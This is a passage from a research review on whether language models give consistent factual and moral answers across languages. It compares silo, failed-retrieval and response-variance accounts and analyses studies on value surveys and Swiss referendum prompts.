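The two results conflict less than they seem to. The first study analysed only facts that a model gets right in English, which excludes facts it lacks altogether. *Paths Not Taken* states no such restriction, so its 78.3% presumably includes facts that Llama-3.2-3B cannot state in any language. Errors on those facts reflect missing knowledge rather than inconsistency. It is unclear how the remaining errors divide between retrieval and conversion.

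Separate evidence suggests that both steps can fail. To test retrieval, *Paths Not Taken* measured how often the model identified the kind of thing a question asked for, such as "religion" in a prompt about the main religion of Thailand. At layer 16, the relevant word ranked first for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. To test conversion, the paper asked the model to translate the answers directly. It got 56.1% right, so it could translate many words that it failed to produce when recalling a fact. Activity in the conversion layers was also only moderately similar during translation and recall, which suggests that recall doesn't make full use of the model's ability to translate. In both studies, interventions on the step thought to be failing recovered some of the missed answers, which is better evidence for the diagnosis than the rankings alone.

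The logit lens can only detect information that it can decode as a word, and *Paths Not Taken* acknowledges that it may be unreliable in early layers. An English answer that the lens doesn't find may therefore still be present in another form. The probes in *Fair Fact-Checking* can detect information about a claim even when it doesn't correspond to any one word. If a probe succeeds in a language where the model's verdicts are wrong, the failure probably lies in a later layer. However, probes can also pick up patterns that the model never uses. Fact-checking is a useful task here because judging a claim true or false is closer in form to answering a yes-or-no moral question than naming a capital is.

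A shared middle stage can form without a dominant language in the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training small models on five languages, with English making up from 90% to 20% of the text, and another model on four languages without English. In all of their 12-layer models, the middle layers used largely the same internal features for every language.

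Harrasse and colleagues traced the weaker performance in Arabic, Chinese and German partly to faint language-specific features in the late layers, which fits the idea of output-stage failure. They also found that Arabic words were often cut into small fragments before reaching the model, so the first few layers had to put them back together. The prompts were simple, though, such as a sentence listing winter, spring, summer and autumn that the model had to finish with the word "seasons". The results show that models process common knowledge in a shared way across languages, but they don't settle what happens to a fact that appears in only one language.

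### Names as the way in

If the store is shared, a model has to get from the question to the right entry, and it does so mainly through the name in the question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, asked 12 models to translate the names, such as "France" and "Paris", in the same 2,619 facts between 17 languages. They call success at this task "entity alignment". They compared it with consistency, which they measured as the number of facts a model stated correctly in both languages divided by the number it stated correctly in at least one.

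Across pairs of languages, the consistency of a model's answers correlated with how well it translated the names in the question and answer. The correlation was above 0.7 in every model for the name in the question, and above 0.5 for the name in the answer. General proficiency could explain some of this, because a model that is good at Korean will probably be better both at translating Korean names and at recalling facts in Korean.

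They also tested whether models could translate the names in each fact. This ability seems close to necessary for consistent recall, since models recalled a fact consistently less than 10% of the time when every translation failed. But it is not enough. LLaMA 8B could translate at least one name in at least one direction for 99% of the facts, yet it recalled only 60% consistently. The Gemma and Qwen models met the same standard on over 99% of the facts they recalled consistently, but this is less informative because nine of the 12 models met it on more than 90% of all the facts, consistent or not.

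The best evidence comes from experiments that changed the prompt. Liu and colleagues replaced the name in the question with its English form or added the English form in parentheses, so that a Japanese question about France's capital contained the word "France". Adding the English form raised consistency in all 12 models, from 0.74 to 0.82 in LLaMA 8B and from 0.39 to 0.55 in OLMo 13B, which learned mainly from English text. Replacing the name raised consistency in 11 of the models but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.24 in the smallest OLMo.

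Adding the English word "France" to a Japanese question about the country's capital doesn't reveal which city is the capital. When the addition turns a wrong answer into a right one, the most likely explanation is that the model had the fact but failed to retrieve it from the Japanese name. Someone who thinks the model has a separate store for each language could reply that the English name gave it access to the English store. But if one English word in a Japanese sentence is enough to do that, the obstacle is the Japanese name rather than the language of the question, and this explanation becomes hard to distinguish from failed retrieval from a shared store.

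### Which account fits better

The strict silo account, which holds that a fact learned in one language is never available in another, is false. The models that Goldman and colleagues tested transferred a good share of their facts, and even Oji and colleagues' small model transferred some. A weaker version, which holds that facts stay tied to some degree to the language the model learned them in, is harder to rule out.

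Both accounts survive partly because researchers have mostly tested them on different kinds of fact. The studies that looked inside models used facts such as the capital of Canada, which appear in text in every major language and which one would expect a model to store in a shared form. Goldman and colleagues, like Hupkes and Bogoychev, used local facts but looked only at the models' answers. A more direct test would be to trace Tobias Meister's name through the layers of a model that gives it in German but not in Japanese. If the name appeared in the middle layers and then disappeared, that would be evidence against the silo account even for local facts.

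Failed retrieval explains more of the current evidence than separate stores do. It explains why naming the source language or adding English names affects the answers, and why some answers appear in the middle layers and then get lost. It also explains why script matters, since names are harder to match across alphabets. Separate stores remain a somewhat plausible explanation for rarely mentioned subjects. But even for these, transfer rises steadily with the number of English mentions, which suggests a difference of degree rather than two kinds of storage.

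But "failed access" may mean that a model fails to recognize a name, retrieve the fact, or convert the answer. The work that traced these faults through the models' layers used models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Premise 1 holds only loosely, because factual inconsistency has several known causes and nobody has shown that any one of them accounts for most of it. Premise 2 requires that a cause also affect moral content, which has to be checked separately for each fault.

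### What each account predicts for value questions

If each language's silo contains its own opinions, a model's verdict on care homes should reflect its training text in the language of the question. Its verdict in Hindi could match the Hindi text and still disagree with an opinion poll in Delhi, because people who write online are not a random sample of speakers, and some of the text in any language is translated from another.

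On this account, improving the model's Hindi would not bring the two verdicts together. More training text tends to make factual answers agree across languages, because reliable sources in every language give 1966 as the year the bridge opened. But on questions of value, more Hindi text would only teach the model more thoroughly what Hindi writers think. If opinions transfer between languages the way facts do, the model should also give more similar verdicts in languages that share a script. Its Indonesian answers would then be closer to its English ones than its Hindi answers are, regardless of what Indonesians believe.

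If failed retrieval is the cause, the model has a single underlying judgment that gets distorted as it processes the question or produces the answer. In a model whose middle layers lean toward English, that judgment would presumably be close to the one it gives in English. Answers in other languages would differ from it where the model handles those languages badly, and the differences would shrink as the model improved. The differing answers would have no particular tendency to match local opinion, but they need not be random either, since a model that fails to retrieve its judgment might fall back on a stock answer, such as a cautious "it depends".

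The various faults probably don't matter equally for values. Output-stage failure is a risk when the answer is an uncommon word with close competitors, as with Ottawa and Toronto. "Yes" and "no" are among the most common words in any language, so conversion is unlikely to fail on a yes-or-no question about care homes, though a long written answer leaves more room for error. The care-home question also contains no names to replace with English ones. One could insert the English for "wrong" or "care home" instead, but these terms may not mean quite the same thing in both languages, so the insertion could change the question.

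A more likely problem is that the model misunderstands the question. If the usual Hindi expression for a care home suggests a place for people whose families have abandoned them, a model could apply the same moral judgment in both languages and still answer differently. The wording would have distorted its interpretation of the question, although one could also say it gave a sensible answer to a slightly different question.

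The prediction of a single judgment also assumes that the model has a stored answer, which is a safer assumption for facts than for values. The logit lens can find "Ottawa" because the question has one right answer. A model may have no stored verdict on care homes and may instead form one each time from considerations such as duty to one's parents and the parent's need for nursing. These considerations could be shared across languages, but some could come up less readily in one language than in another, much as Geipel and colleagues propose for people. Access would then have failed, but the Hindi answer would not be a distorted version of an existing judgment.

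If a model handles a language badly and text in that language also expresses different opinions, both accounts predict a verdict different from the English one, so a gap between English and Hindi does not by itself support either account. Comparing two languages in which the model does equally well on facts but whose texts disagree about care homes would be more useful. The separate-stores account predicts different verdicts in those two languages, while the failed-retrieval account predicts the same verdict. The predictions reverse when English is compared with a language that the model handles badly but whose text agrees with English text about care homes.

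## Random error or a changed preferred answer

The silo and retrieval accounts both assume that something goes wrong with the fact itself when someone asks for it in the target language. Piratla and colleagues, at Google, propose instead that the model's most likely answer is the same in both languages but has a lower probability in the target language. If so, an answer of 1974 in Hindi is probably a random sampling error. This matters for the causal reading because the account requires neither a source language nor a name that the model must recognize, so it could apply to a verdict on care homes as easily as to a date.

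### The same answer with less confidence

For any question, a model in effect gives each possible answer a score. Let $z$ be the list of scores, with one entry per answer, and let $\alpha$ be a positive number that scales them all. The probability that the model gives answer $k$ is then

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha z_j}}$$

The answer with the highest score is the modal answer, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A large $\alpha$ makes the model give that answer almost every time, while an $\alpha$ near zero makes all answers about equally likely. Piratla and colleagues fix the length of $z$ at 1, so $\alpha$ scales confidence. They also ignore differences in wording, so "order of Santiago" and "ordre de Santiago" count as one answer.

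In the source language, the scores are $z_s$ and the scale is $\alpha_s$. In the target language there are two possibilities:

- For a share $\pi$ of questions, the scores are still $z_s$ but the scale is a smaller number, $\alpha_t$. The modal answer is unchanged and the response variance is higher. The paper calls this unbiased error.
- For the remaining share, $1 - \pi$, the scores are a different list, $z_b$, with a different answer at the top. This is a modal shift, which the paper calls biased error.

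When there are only two possible answers, the loss of confidence means that the odds in the target language are the odds in the source language raised to the power $\alpha_t/\alpha_s$. Suppose a model gives an answer 80% of the time in Portuguese (odds of 4 to 1) and 60% of the time in Hindi (1.5 to 1). The power is then about 0.29. At the same power, an answer given 99% of the time in Portuguese would be given about 79% of the time in Hindi. So if the account is right, the model's answers in the two languages should match more often on questions where it is more confident in the source language.

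### What voting does to each kind of error

Suppose the bridge question offers two options, 1966 and 1974, and the model picks 1966 in 80% of its Portuguese answers. If it also picks 1966 in 60% of its Hindi answers, a Portuguese answer and a Hindi answer will match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. If it picks 1974 in 60% of its Hindi answers, the probability is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44%. Someone who asks each question once per language would need many questions to tell these two cases apart.

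Majority voting separates them. One asks the question many times in each language, takes the most common answer in each, and compares the two.

| Answers drawn per language | Votes agree if both languages favor 1966 | Votes agree if Hindi favors 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 44% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With enough draws, the vote in each language gives the model's most likely answer in that language, so agreement rises toward 100% when those answers match and falls toward zero when they differ. The table shows that this happens slowly when the model is close to undecided. After 11 draws, the less likely answer still wins the Hindi vote about a quarter of the time, so some of the remaining disagreement is random error.

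### The experiments

Piratla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, drawing ten answers per question at the default temperature. They used ECLeKTic, the benchmark of facts from single-language Wikipedia articles, and a mixed-language version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In mixed-language MMLU, the answer options appear in randomly chosen languages, and the original question serves as the source-language version. They estimated $\pi$ at about 0.9 on ECLeKTic and 0.95 on mixed-language MMLU.

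One of their example questions, from a Hindi article, asks when the Indian sports organization Kreeda Bharti was established. In Hindi, Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gives the correct answer, 1992. In other languages its answers vary widely but center on about the right year, averaging 1991.7, give or take 8.4 years, at the default temperature. The researchers argue that a model with no access to the fact would have guessed over a much wider range.

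About 18% of ECLeKTic's questions ask for a year, which makes the answers easy to compare without a judge model. On these questions, accuracy in the target languages rose as the researchers combined more answers. With ten answers combined, the difference in accuracy between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant in three of the four models shown. This result is fairly weak because 18% of the benchmark is only about 70 distinct questions, too few to reliably detect a gap of several points.

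Piratla and colleagues also put up to five translations of the question into a single prompt. The share of questions that a model got right in both the source and the target language rose from 40.2% to 45.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5, and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. They take this as further evidence for the variance account, since combining several inputs should average out random error. However, each translation also gives the model another form of the names in the question, so the same gain would be expected if the errors came from failed retrieval. On the much smaller set of facts from Hebrew or Indonesian articles, asked in one of those two languages, GPT-5's score instead fell from 46.6% to 31.0%.

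### Whether 0.9 means what it seems to

$\pi$ is a share of all questions, including those the model answers correctly in every language, so a $\pi$ of 0.9 does not mean that variance causes nine tenths of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 59.9% of ECLeKTic questions correctly in the source language and 49.0% in the target languages, a gap of 10.9 points. If the modal answer changed on the remaining tenth of the questions, that could explain nearly the whole gap by itself.

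The way the researchers estimated $\pi$ raises further doubts. ECLeKTic's answers are free text, so they converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distance between the average embeddings for the source and target languages. This distance shrank steadily as they averaged more answers, which they present as a sign of unbiased error. It would have shrunk in either case. With $n$ independent answers in each language, the expected squared distance is

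$$\mathbb{E}[d^2] = \lVert \mu_s - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \frac{v_s + v_t}{n}$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the averages one would get from unlimited draws, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ measure the spread of the answers. The second term falls as $n$ grows, whether or not $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the same. Votes move in opposite directions for the two kinds of error, but averages don't, so the informative quantity is the level at which the distance stops falling.

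The estimate of $\pi$ does use that level. The researchers worked out the typical distance between correct answers, which differ in wording, and counted the questions whose distance after ten draws fell within the margin of error around that figure. But they pooled the answers from all eleven target languages before averaging. If the model's modal answer changed in Japanese and Korean but stayed the same in the other nine, the pooled average could still be close to the source. Two sentences that differ only in a year or a surname may also have similar embeddings.

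For MMLU, the researchers compared the top option in the two versions of each question. When it changed, they scored the mismatch as the difference between the probabilities of the source version's top option in the two versions. In the example where the top option is 1966 in Portuguese, at 80%, and 1974 in Hindi, at 60%, the Hindi probability of 1966 is 40%, so the mismatch is only 0.4 instead of 1. If every question were like this, the estimate of $\pi$ would be 0.6, even though the true value would be zero. The discount is reasonable because a near-tie can flip by chance with ten draws, but it makes 0.95 an overestimate of the share of questions with an unchanged top option. The MMLU test also covers only English, French, German, Spanish and Italian, which share an alphabet and are among the easiest languages to transfer facts between.

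The test of whether agreement rises with confidence is more direct, because for the year questions it compares actual majority votes. Agreement did rise, and was nearly complete where the model was surest in the source language. The variance account predicts this, but the silo account can explain it too, because the facts a model is surest of are probably the ones that many texts mention, and those are more likely to appear in several languages.

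### Why temperature zero is no substitute

Setting the temperature to zero takes less computation than sampling repeatedly, but it may not give the modal answer. When Piratla and colleagues tried it on the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1986 every time. When asked what year Lake Fucino was declared drained (1878), the model answered 1870 at temperature zero and 1875 on average at the default setting.

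This is probably because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. At temperature zero, the program picks the most likely piece of text at each step, which produces a single chain of reasoning. Other chains may be individually less likely but far more numerous, and most of them may end in a different year. The modal answer is the one with the highest total probability across all chains.

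For the same reason, a difference between languages at temperature zero doesn't prove a modal shift if the model reasons before answering. This problem doesn't arise when the answer is a single symbol with no reasoning before it. Labat and colleagues took the most probable option on their multiple-choice value questions, so the language-specific answers they found are modal shifts rather than bad draws.

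### Evidence that voting does not help

If the model's most common answer in the target language is usually right, a majority vote over repeated attempts should improve accuracy. Diskind and colleagues found no improvement on facts with Wikipedia coverage in all 13 languages they tested. When the model reasoned in the language of the question, a single attempt was right 62.1% of the time, and a majority vote over 13 such attempts was right 61.2%. When the model chose which language to reason in, a single attempt was right 70.4% of the time.

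Voting didn't reliably close the gaps between languages either. The accuracy gap between English and Japanese shrank from 20.0 to 16.7 points, but the gap between English and Hebrew grew from 10.4 to 15.6. Accuracy fell slightly in English, so the way votes were counted may have hidden some benefit. Another method of combining the thirteen answers gave 64.0%, still well short of 70.4%.

At least one of the thirteen answers was right for 76.1% of the questions. So on about 15% of the questions, the model produced the right answer at least once in the language of the question, but that answer lost the vote. Some of these right answers will have been lucky guesses. Where they weren't, and the model favors the right answer in another language, there is a modal shift without a silo, because the model can access the fact in the language of the question but gives a different answer more often.

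Results on math problems hint at the same conclusion, though more weakly. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) sampled 32 answers to each problem in each language from the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, and found that the answers were more consistent within a language than across languages.

### What remains of the silo account

Despite these problems, the results make silos an unlikely main explanation for the languages tested. The Kreeda Bharti answers cluster around the correct year, 1992, even outside Hindi. A model with no information about the organization might infer from its name that it was Indian and modern, but guesses based on the name alone would center on the correct year only by coincidence. Similar patterns appear for several other questions in the paper.

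The paper also reports that the number of languages that mention a name was a poor guide to the number in which the model answered correctly. In almost every language, the model correctly answered a question about which part of the Goddess's body fell at Pavagadh, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

Silos could still explain why the modal answer changes on some questions. They may matter more for languages with little training text, and Piratla and colleagues say their analysis may not apply to those languages. Oji and colleagues found that few facts transferred from English to Persian, but they used a small model and artificially removed text, so their result doesn't conflict with a high $\pi$ in large models.

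The variance account is also partly compatible with failed retrieval. If a model retrieves the right fact only weakly from the Hebrew spelling of a name, the right answer will still be the most likely one, but by a smaller margin, which will look like a smaller $\alpha_t$. Replacing the names in target-language questions with their source-language forms removed 60 to 70% of the gap in Gemini 2.0 models. The researchers leave open why confidence drops in the target language. Response variance therefore describes the error but doesn't supply the known cause that premise 1 requires.

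### The same test on value questions

If moral inconsistency comes from random variation in a model's answers, it should shrink as more answers are sampled in each language, and it should be greatest on the questions where the model is least sure. A change in the preferred answer could produce inconsistency even where the model gives the same verdict nearly every time within each language. One could test this by asking a model the care-home question perhaps a hundred times in each language and comparing how often it gives each verdict. No published study seems to have done this for moral questions.

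Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, come closest. They asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about up to 105 short moral stories in six languages, and repeated some of the prompts three times. When the models answered a plain question in one free-form sentence, the three verdicts differed on only 2.5% of the repeated prompts. With two possible verdicts, this implies any two repeats disagree about 1.7% of the time.

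On a scale from 0 to 1, the same model's score for a story differed between languages by an average of 0.07. If the verdicts came from the same distribution in both languages, sampling would produce an average difference of at most about 0.017, so most of the difference would probably remain after a vote. The 0.017 is a rough estimate because the 2.5% it is based on covers only prompts where all three answers took a clear side.

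This is a problem for the variance account of moral inconsistency, because the variance is so small. Two other studies also found small effects of sampling. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) asked questions in English at a temperature of 1, and all the repeats of a question gave the same answer in 40% of cases. In the typical model, differences between repeats accounted for 9.8% of the variation across forms of a question, and the form accounted for the rest. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared value-laden decisions by four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 and found no significant change in the distribution of answers, though individual answers could still have flipped in both directions.

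The evidence is mixed on whether languages differ most where the model is unsure. On the 46 stories for which every model gave scorable free-sentence verdicts in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, the average difference between languages was only 0.015, about what sampling could produce. The larger differences therefore seem to come mostly from stories on which at least one model hedged. But when Huang and colleagues had models choose between two lettered statements, the differences were largest for stories that people find acceptable (0.14), smaller for contested ones (0.09) and smallest for clear violations (0.05). If human disagreement predicted a model's uncertainty well, the contested stories should have shown the largest differences. It may predict it poorly, since verdicts also differed most between models on the acceptable stories.

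Powdthavee (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, asked six models in nine languages to rate how acceptable an action was from 1 to 5. Average ratings varied more between languages for stories that left it unclear whether public institutions were working properly than for stories about private matters (p = .007). The difference was not significant in the closer comparison, with versions of the same stories that spelled out the institutional failure (p = .086). Average ratings also can't distinguish random error from a changed preferred answer. If a model's most common rating is 1 in both English and Hindi but it gives 2 or 3 more often in Hindi, its Hindi average will be higher even though its preferred answer is the same.

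A difference that survives voting may also come from a translation error rather than a difference in moral judgment. Piratla and colleagues checked some of the factual questions on which voting had not produced agreement and found translation errors. A "Rock Basement" festival had become a "Rock Cellar" festival in Chinese, and in MMLU questions about whether statements were right or wrong, "wrong" was sometimes translated as "bad". Mistranslating "wrong" could do more damage in a moral question, where it is often the most important word.

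Even a correct translation can change what "yes" means. When asked "Do you not oppose this?", some models say yes to mean that they oppose it and others to mean that they don't, and the convention varies with the language and the phrasing. Huang and colleagues found that the meaning assigned to the opening yes or no by a fixed rule contradicted the rest of the sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions of this kind, compared with 3.3% of replies to plain questions. Repeated draws of the same prompt would reproduce such an error, so a vote on value questions needs several independently translated wordings in each language, as well as repeated draws of each.

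## How value answers change with the language, and whether the scores compare with those for facts

Labat and colleagues varied almost everything about their questions except the wording. They wanted to decide between two hypotheses. On the polyglot hypothesis, a model is like a person who speaks several languages and gives the same answer in all of them. On the multitude hypothesis, it is like a collection of monolingual models with different values, so its answer depends on the language of the question. Neither hypothesis held in every case, and one of the questions on which the models' answers changed with the language is very close to the care-home question.

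### Twenty-four survey questions in eight languages

The questions and their human translations come from the European Values Study, a survey that has run in many European countries since 1981. In the existing files, some questions were paired with the wrong translation or with none, so Labat and colleagues realigned them and released 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. They tested the 24 that have a five-point answer scale. Fifteen of these are statements to agree or disagree with, and nine ask how concerned the respondent is about the living conditions of groups such as neighbors, immigrants or the elderly.

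Each question went to a model in 5,760 versions, or 720 per language. The 720 versions combined all 120 orders of the five options with two kinds of label (letters or numbers) and three ways of ending the prompt.

The researchers first tried ten of the questions on 32 open models and kept the seven models whose most common answer covered, on average, more than 40% of a question's versions, twice the share expected by chance. All seven were instruction-tuned and had between 7 and 72 billion parameters. The most consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, gave its most common answer 59% of the time over all 24 questions, or 77% after the researchers merged the five options into agree, neutral and disagree.

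### How much of the variation goes with the language

To measure how much a model's answers to a question varied, the researchers used entropy:

$$H(R) = -\sum_r p_r \log_2 p_r$$

$p_r$ is the share of versions in which the model gave answer $r$. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two answers. With three possible answers, the maximum is 1.585 bits.

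Mutual information is the amount by which the entropy falls, on average, once one knows the language $L$:

$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L)$$

Suppose a model answers the care-home question equally often in English and Hindi. If it always says no in English and yes in Hindi, the entropy of its answers is 1 bit, and the mutual information between language and answer is also 1 bit, because the language determines the answer. If it says yes 20% of the time in English and 80% in Hindi, the entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is only 0.28 bits. If it says yes half the time in both languages, the mutual information is zero, even though its answers are erratic.

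The table gives the averages over the 24 questions, in bits, on the three-point scale.

| Model | Total entropy | Explained by language | Explained by answer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.05 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
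| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.09 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Language explains between 17% and 33% of the variation, while the labels and prompt endings explain almost none. The researchers always took the most probable option, so the remaining variation isn't random and must come from combinations of factors, such as an answer order that matters only in Czech.

Labat and colleagues conclude that language is the most informative of the four things they varied. They base this on a normalized version of mutual information, which is higher for language (0.08 to 0.15) than for answer order (about 0.05 to 0.06) in every model they kept. But the normalization favors language heavily:

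$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(R;X)}{H(R) + H(X)}$$

$X$ is the factor the researchers varied, such as language or order. Eight equally common languages have an entropy of 3 bits, and 120 equally common orders have an entropy of 6.9 bits, so if language and order explained the same amount, language would have about twice the normalized value.

Correcting for the number of orders makes sense, because a variable with many values can look informative by chance. But with 5,760 answers per question, chance should add only about 0.03 bits to the figure for order. Subtracting that would put language level with order or slightly ahead in every model. So the ranking is probably right, but the language of a question matters only a little more than the order of the options, which has nothing to do with values.

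The 25 models that failed the screening show why low mutual information is not the same as consistency. On the ten trial questions, language explained only 0.015 bits for the version of Llama 3.1 70B without instruction tuning, far less than for any model in the table. But answer order explained 0.93 bits, because the model chose largely by position in every language.

### Questions that divide by language

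The averages hide large differences between questions. These are the figures for eight of them, averaged over the seven models.

| Statement, shortened | Total entropy | Explained by language |
|---|---|---|
| Men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| I would give part of my income to prevent pollution | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples | 0.54 | 0.15 |
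| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 1.34 | 0.20 |
| It is a duty to society to have children | 1.36 | 0.38 |
| Work should always come first | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| Caring for a seriously ill parent is mainly the adult child's duty | 1.24 | 0.43 |
| You need a job to fully develop your talents | 1.31 | 0.56 |

All seven models mostly rejected the statement about men's right to a job in all eight languages. They were almost as uniform in accepting same-sex parents and in agreeing to pay for less pollution, which the researchers label environmental taxes. The only exceptions came from Qwen 2.5 7B, whose most common answer to each of these two statements was neutral in one language. Language had the largest effect on answers about work and family duty. Labat and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness may have made the answers on discrimination and the environment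 uniform, but testing this hypothesis requires evidence from inside the training process.

Part of the split has a simpler explanation. The mutual information between language and answer can't exceed the total variation in the answers, so it must be small on a question where a model nearly always gives the same answer. Language explains 38% of the variation on men's right to a job and 35% on caring for parents, so the two questions differ mainly in how much the answers vary, and much less in the share of that variation that language explains.

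But this doesn't explain everything. The models' answers were about as unsettled on whether environmental threats are exaggerated as on whether one needs a job to develop one's talents, yet language explains 15% of the variation on the first question and 43% on the second. That difference is better evidence that something about particular questions makes the language matter.

It is less clear that this variation is moral. The item whose answers vary most with language is whether people need a job to develop their talents, which is at least partly a factual question about how people develop. Translation may also contribute to the variation, because in several languages one word, such as the Spanish *trabajo*, can mean either a job or work in general.

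A poor translation of "duty", which appears in both family statements, seems an unlikely cause because it would probably have affected "Work is a duty towards society" too. For that statement, language explained only 0.25 bits, and no model's most common answer was to disagree in any language.

On some items the languages do not even pose the same question. The English statement on national preference asks whether employers should favor British people over immigrants when jobs are scarce, while the other national questionnaires name their own nationals. Four of the questions about concern name the country as well. Even so, the bigger disagreement on national preference was between models. Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed with it in seven of the eight languages, and Qwen 2.5 72B mostly disagreed in seven. (The paper's discussion gives this statement the number 41 at one point. It is number 40,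 and 41 is the one about men and women.)

### Modal shifts, some of them shallow

The researchers also list each model's most common answer to each question in each language, which shows whether that answer changes with the language. In 56 of the 168 combinations of model and question, the most common answer is the same in all eight languages. In 44, it is agreement in at least one language and disagreement in another. In the remaining 68, the only difference is that the most common answer is neutral in some languages. That difference can be mild, especially on the questions about concern, where "to a certain extent" counts as neutral.

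Llama 3.1 70B shows several patterns on its own.

- On needing a job to develop one's talents, it mostly agreed in seven languages and disagreed in one. Language explained 0.53 of the 0.94 bits of variation. A model that answered identically in seven languages and gave the opposite answer every time in the eighth would score 0.54, so this looks like a clear modal shift in a single language.
- On caring for an ill parent, it mostly agreed in all eight languages, yet language still explained 0.27 of 0.62 bits. The preferred answer stayed the same, and the model was more settled on it in some languages than in others. This resembles the loss of confidence that Piratla and colleagues describe for facts.
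- On whether work should always come first, two languages favored agreement, three were neutral and three favored disagreement. But about two thirds of the variation remained within each language, so the preferences were weak.

The smaller Qwen 2.5 7B did split by language on caring for parents. It mostly agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three, and language explained more than half of the variation in its answers. So the value answers show both response variance and modal shifts, with many modal shifts on the divided questions.

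The spread here comes from formatting rather than repeated sampling, so it is not quite the response variance that the majority-vote test measures. The shifts could also look more important than they are, because the most common answer in a language may lead by only a few of the 720 versions. In addition, each question had only one wording per language, so an oddity in the Norwegian translation, for example, would appear in all 720 Norwegian versions and look like a stable Norwegian opinion. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test paraphrases.

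### Swiss ballots in four languages

Barmettler asked models to decide on concrete proposals, which are closer to what a voter might ask a chatbot about. For each of the 48 referenda, the model read the short summary from the government's booklet in German, French, Italian or Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers. The results for GPT-5.4 and Mistral Large were the furthest apart.

| Model | Consistent across languages | Yes votes, lowest to highest language |
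|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46–48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46–50% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45–52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6–17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54–60% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 40–54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54–94% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17–82% |

GPT-5.4's top score means that it changed its answer on one of the 48 referendums, and Mistral Large's bottom score means that it changed on 24. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused so often that Barmettler left it out.

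Refusals also affect the scores of the models that remain. Barmettler dropped refusals from the comparison, so if a model refused a question in Romansh, only its other three answers had to match. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so it had fewer answers to match on about 20 of the 48 referenda, yet it still got the lowest score. Its 82% of yes votes in Romansh is based on about 28 answers. Counting the refusals as no votes would lower that figure to about 48%, still well above its 17% in German.

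Changing the language did not always affect the answers more than other changes did. Barmettler also varied how much of the booklet the models read, and their answers were 81% to 96% consistent across the three lengths. Across languages, five of the eight models were about that consistent or more so. Command A was slightly below that range, and only Llama and Mistral were far below it.

A statistical test compared how often each model switched from no to yes between two languages with how often it switched from yes to no. The difference was significant only for Llama, in the three comparisons involving Italian, and for Mistral, in four of its six comparisons. Llama said yes to 94% of the proposals in Italian. A yes was the progressive vote on 23 of the proposals and the conservative vote on 17, so approving nearly all of them does not express a political view. Llama is probably just more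 inclined to say yes in Italian. The other six models' changes showed no reliable lean toward yes or no. That would fit small disturbances on close questions, although 48 items are too few to rule out a moderate lean.

### An older result that depended on the measure

In 2024, Moore and colleagues found that models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o gave relatively consistent answers to questions that GPT-4 had written and translated. The answers were less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia. Moore and colleagues also found that models without fine-tuning were more consistent than fine-tuned ones, but Labat and colleagues found the opposite two years later.

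The two studies may conflict because they measured consistency differently. Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to each option, so a model that gives every option about the same probability in every language will look highly consistent. Labat and colleagues recorded only the top option, which in such a model can switch after a very small change to the prompt, making the model look inconsistent.

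### What stops the scores from lining up with factual ones

Mistral's 50% is hard to compare with a factual consistency score, partly because accuracy on facts guarantees some consistency. In a hypothetical example from Resck and colleagues, a model that answers 60% of questions correctly in each of two languages must give the same answer in both on at least 20% of them. At 80% accuracy, the minimum is 60%. Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so accuracy can't set a minimum for them.

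Diskind and colleagues developed a way to separate consistency from accuracy on factual questions. They sort pairs of answers into those where both are right, one is right or neither is right, and measure how often the answers agree in each group. When a new prompting method changes the accuracy, they calculate how much agreement one would expect if only the sizes of the groups had changed:

$$\text{expected agreement} = \sum_s P_{\text{old}}(\text{agree} \mid s)\; P_{\text{new}}(s)$$

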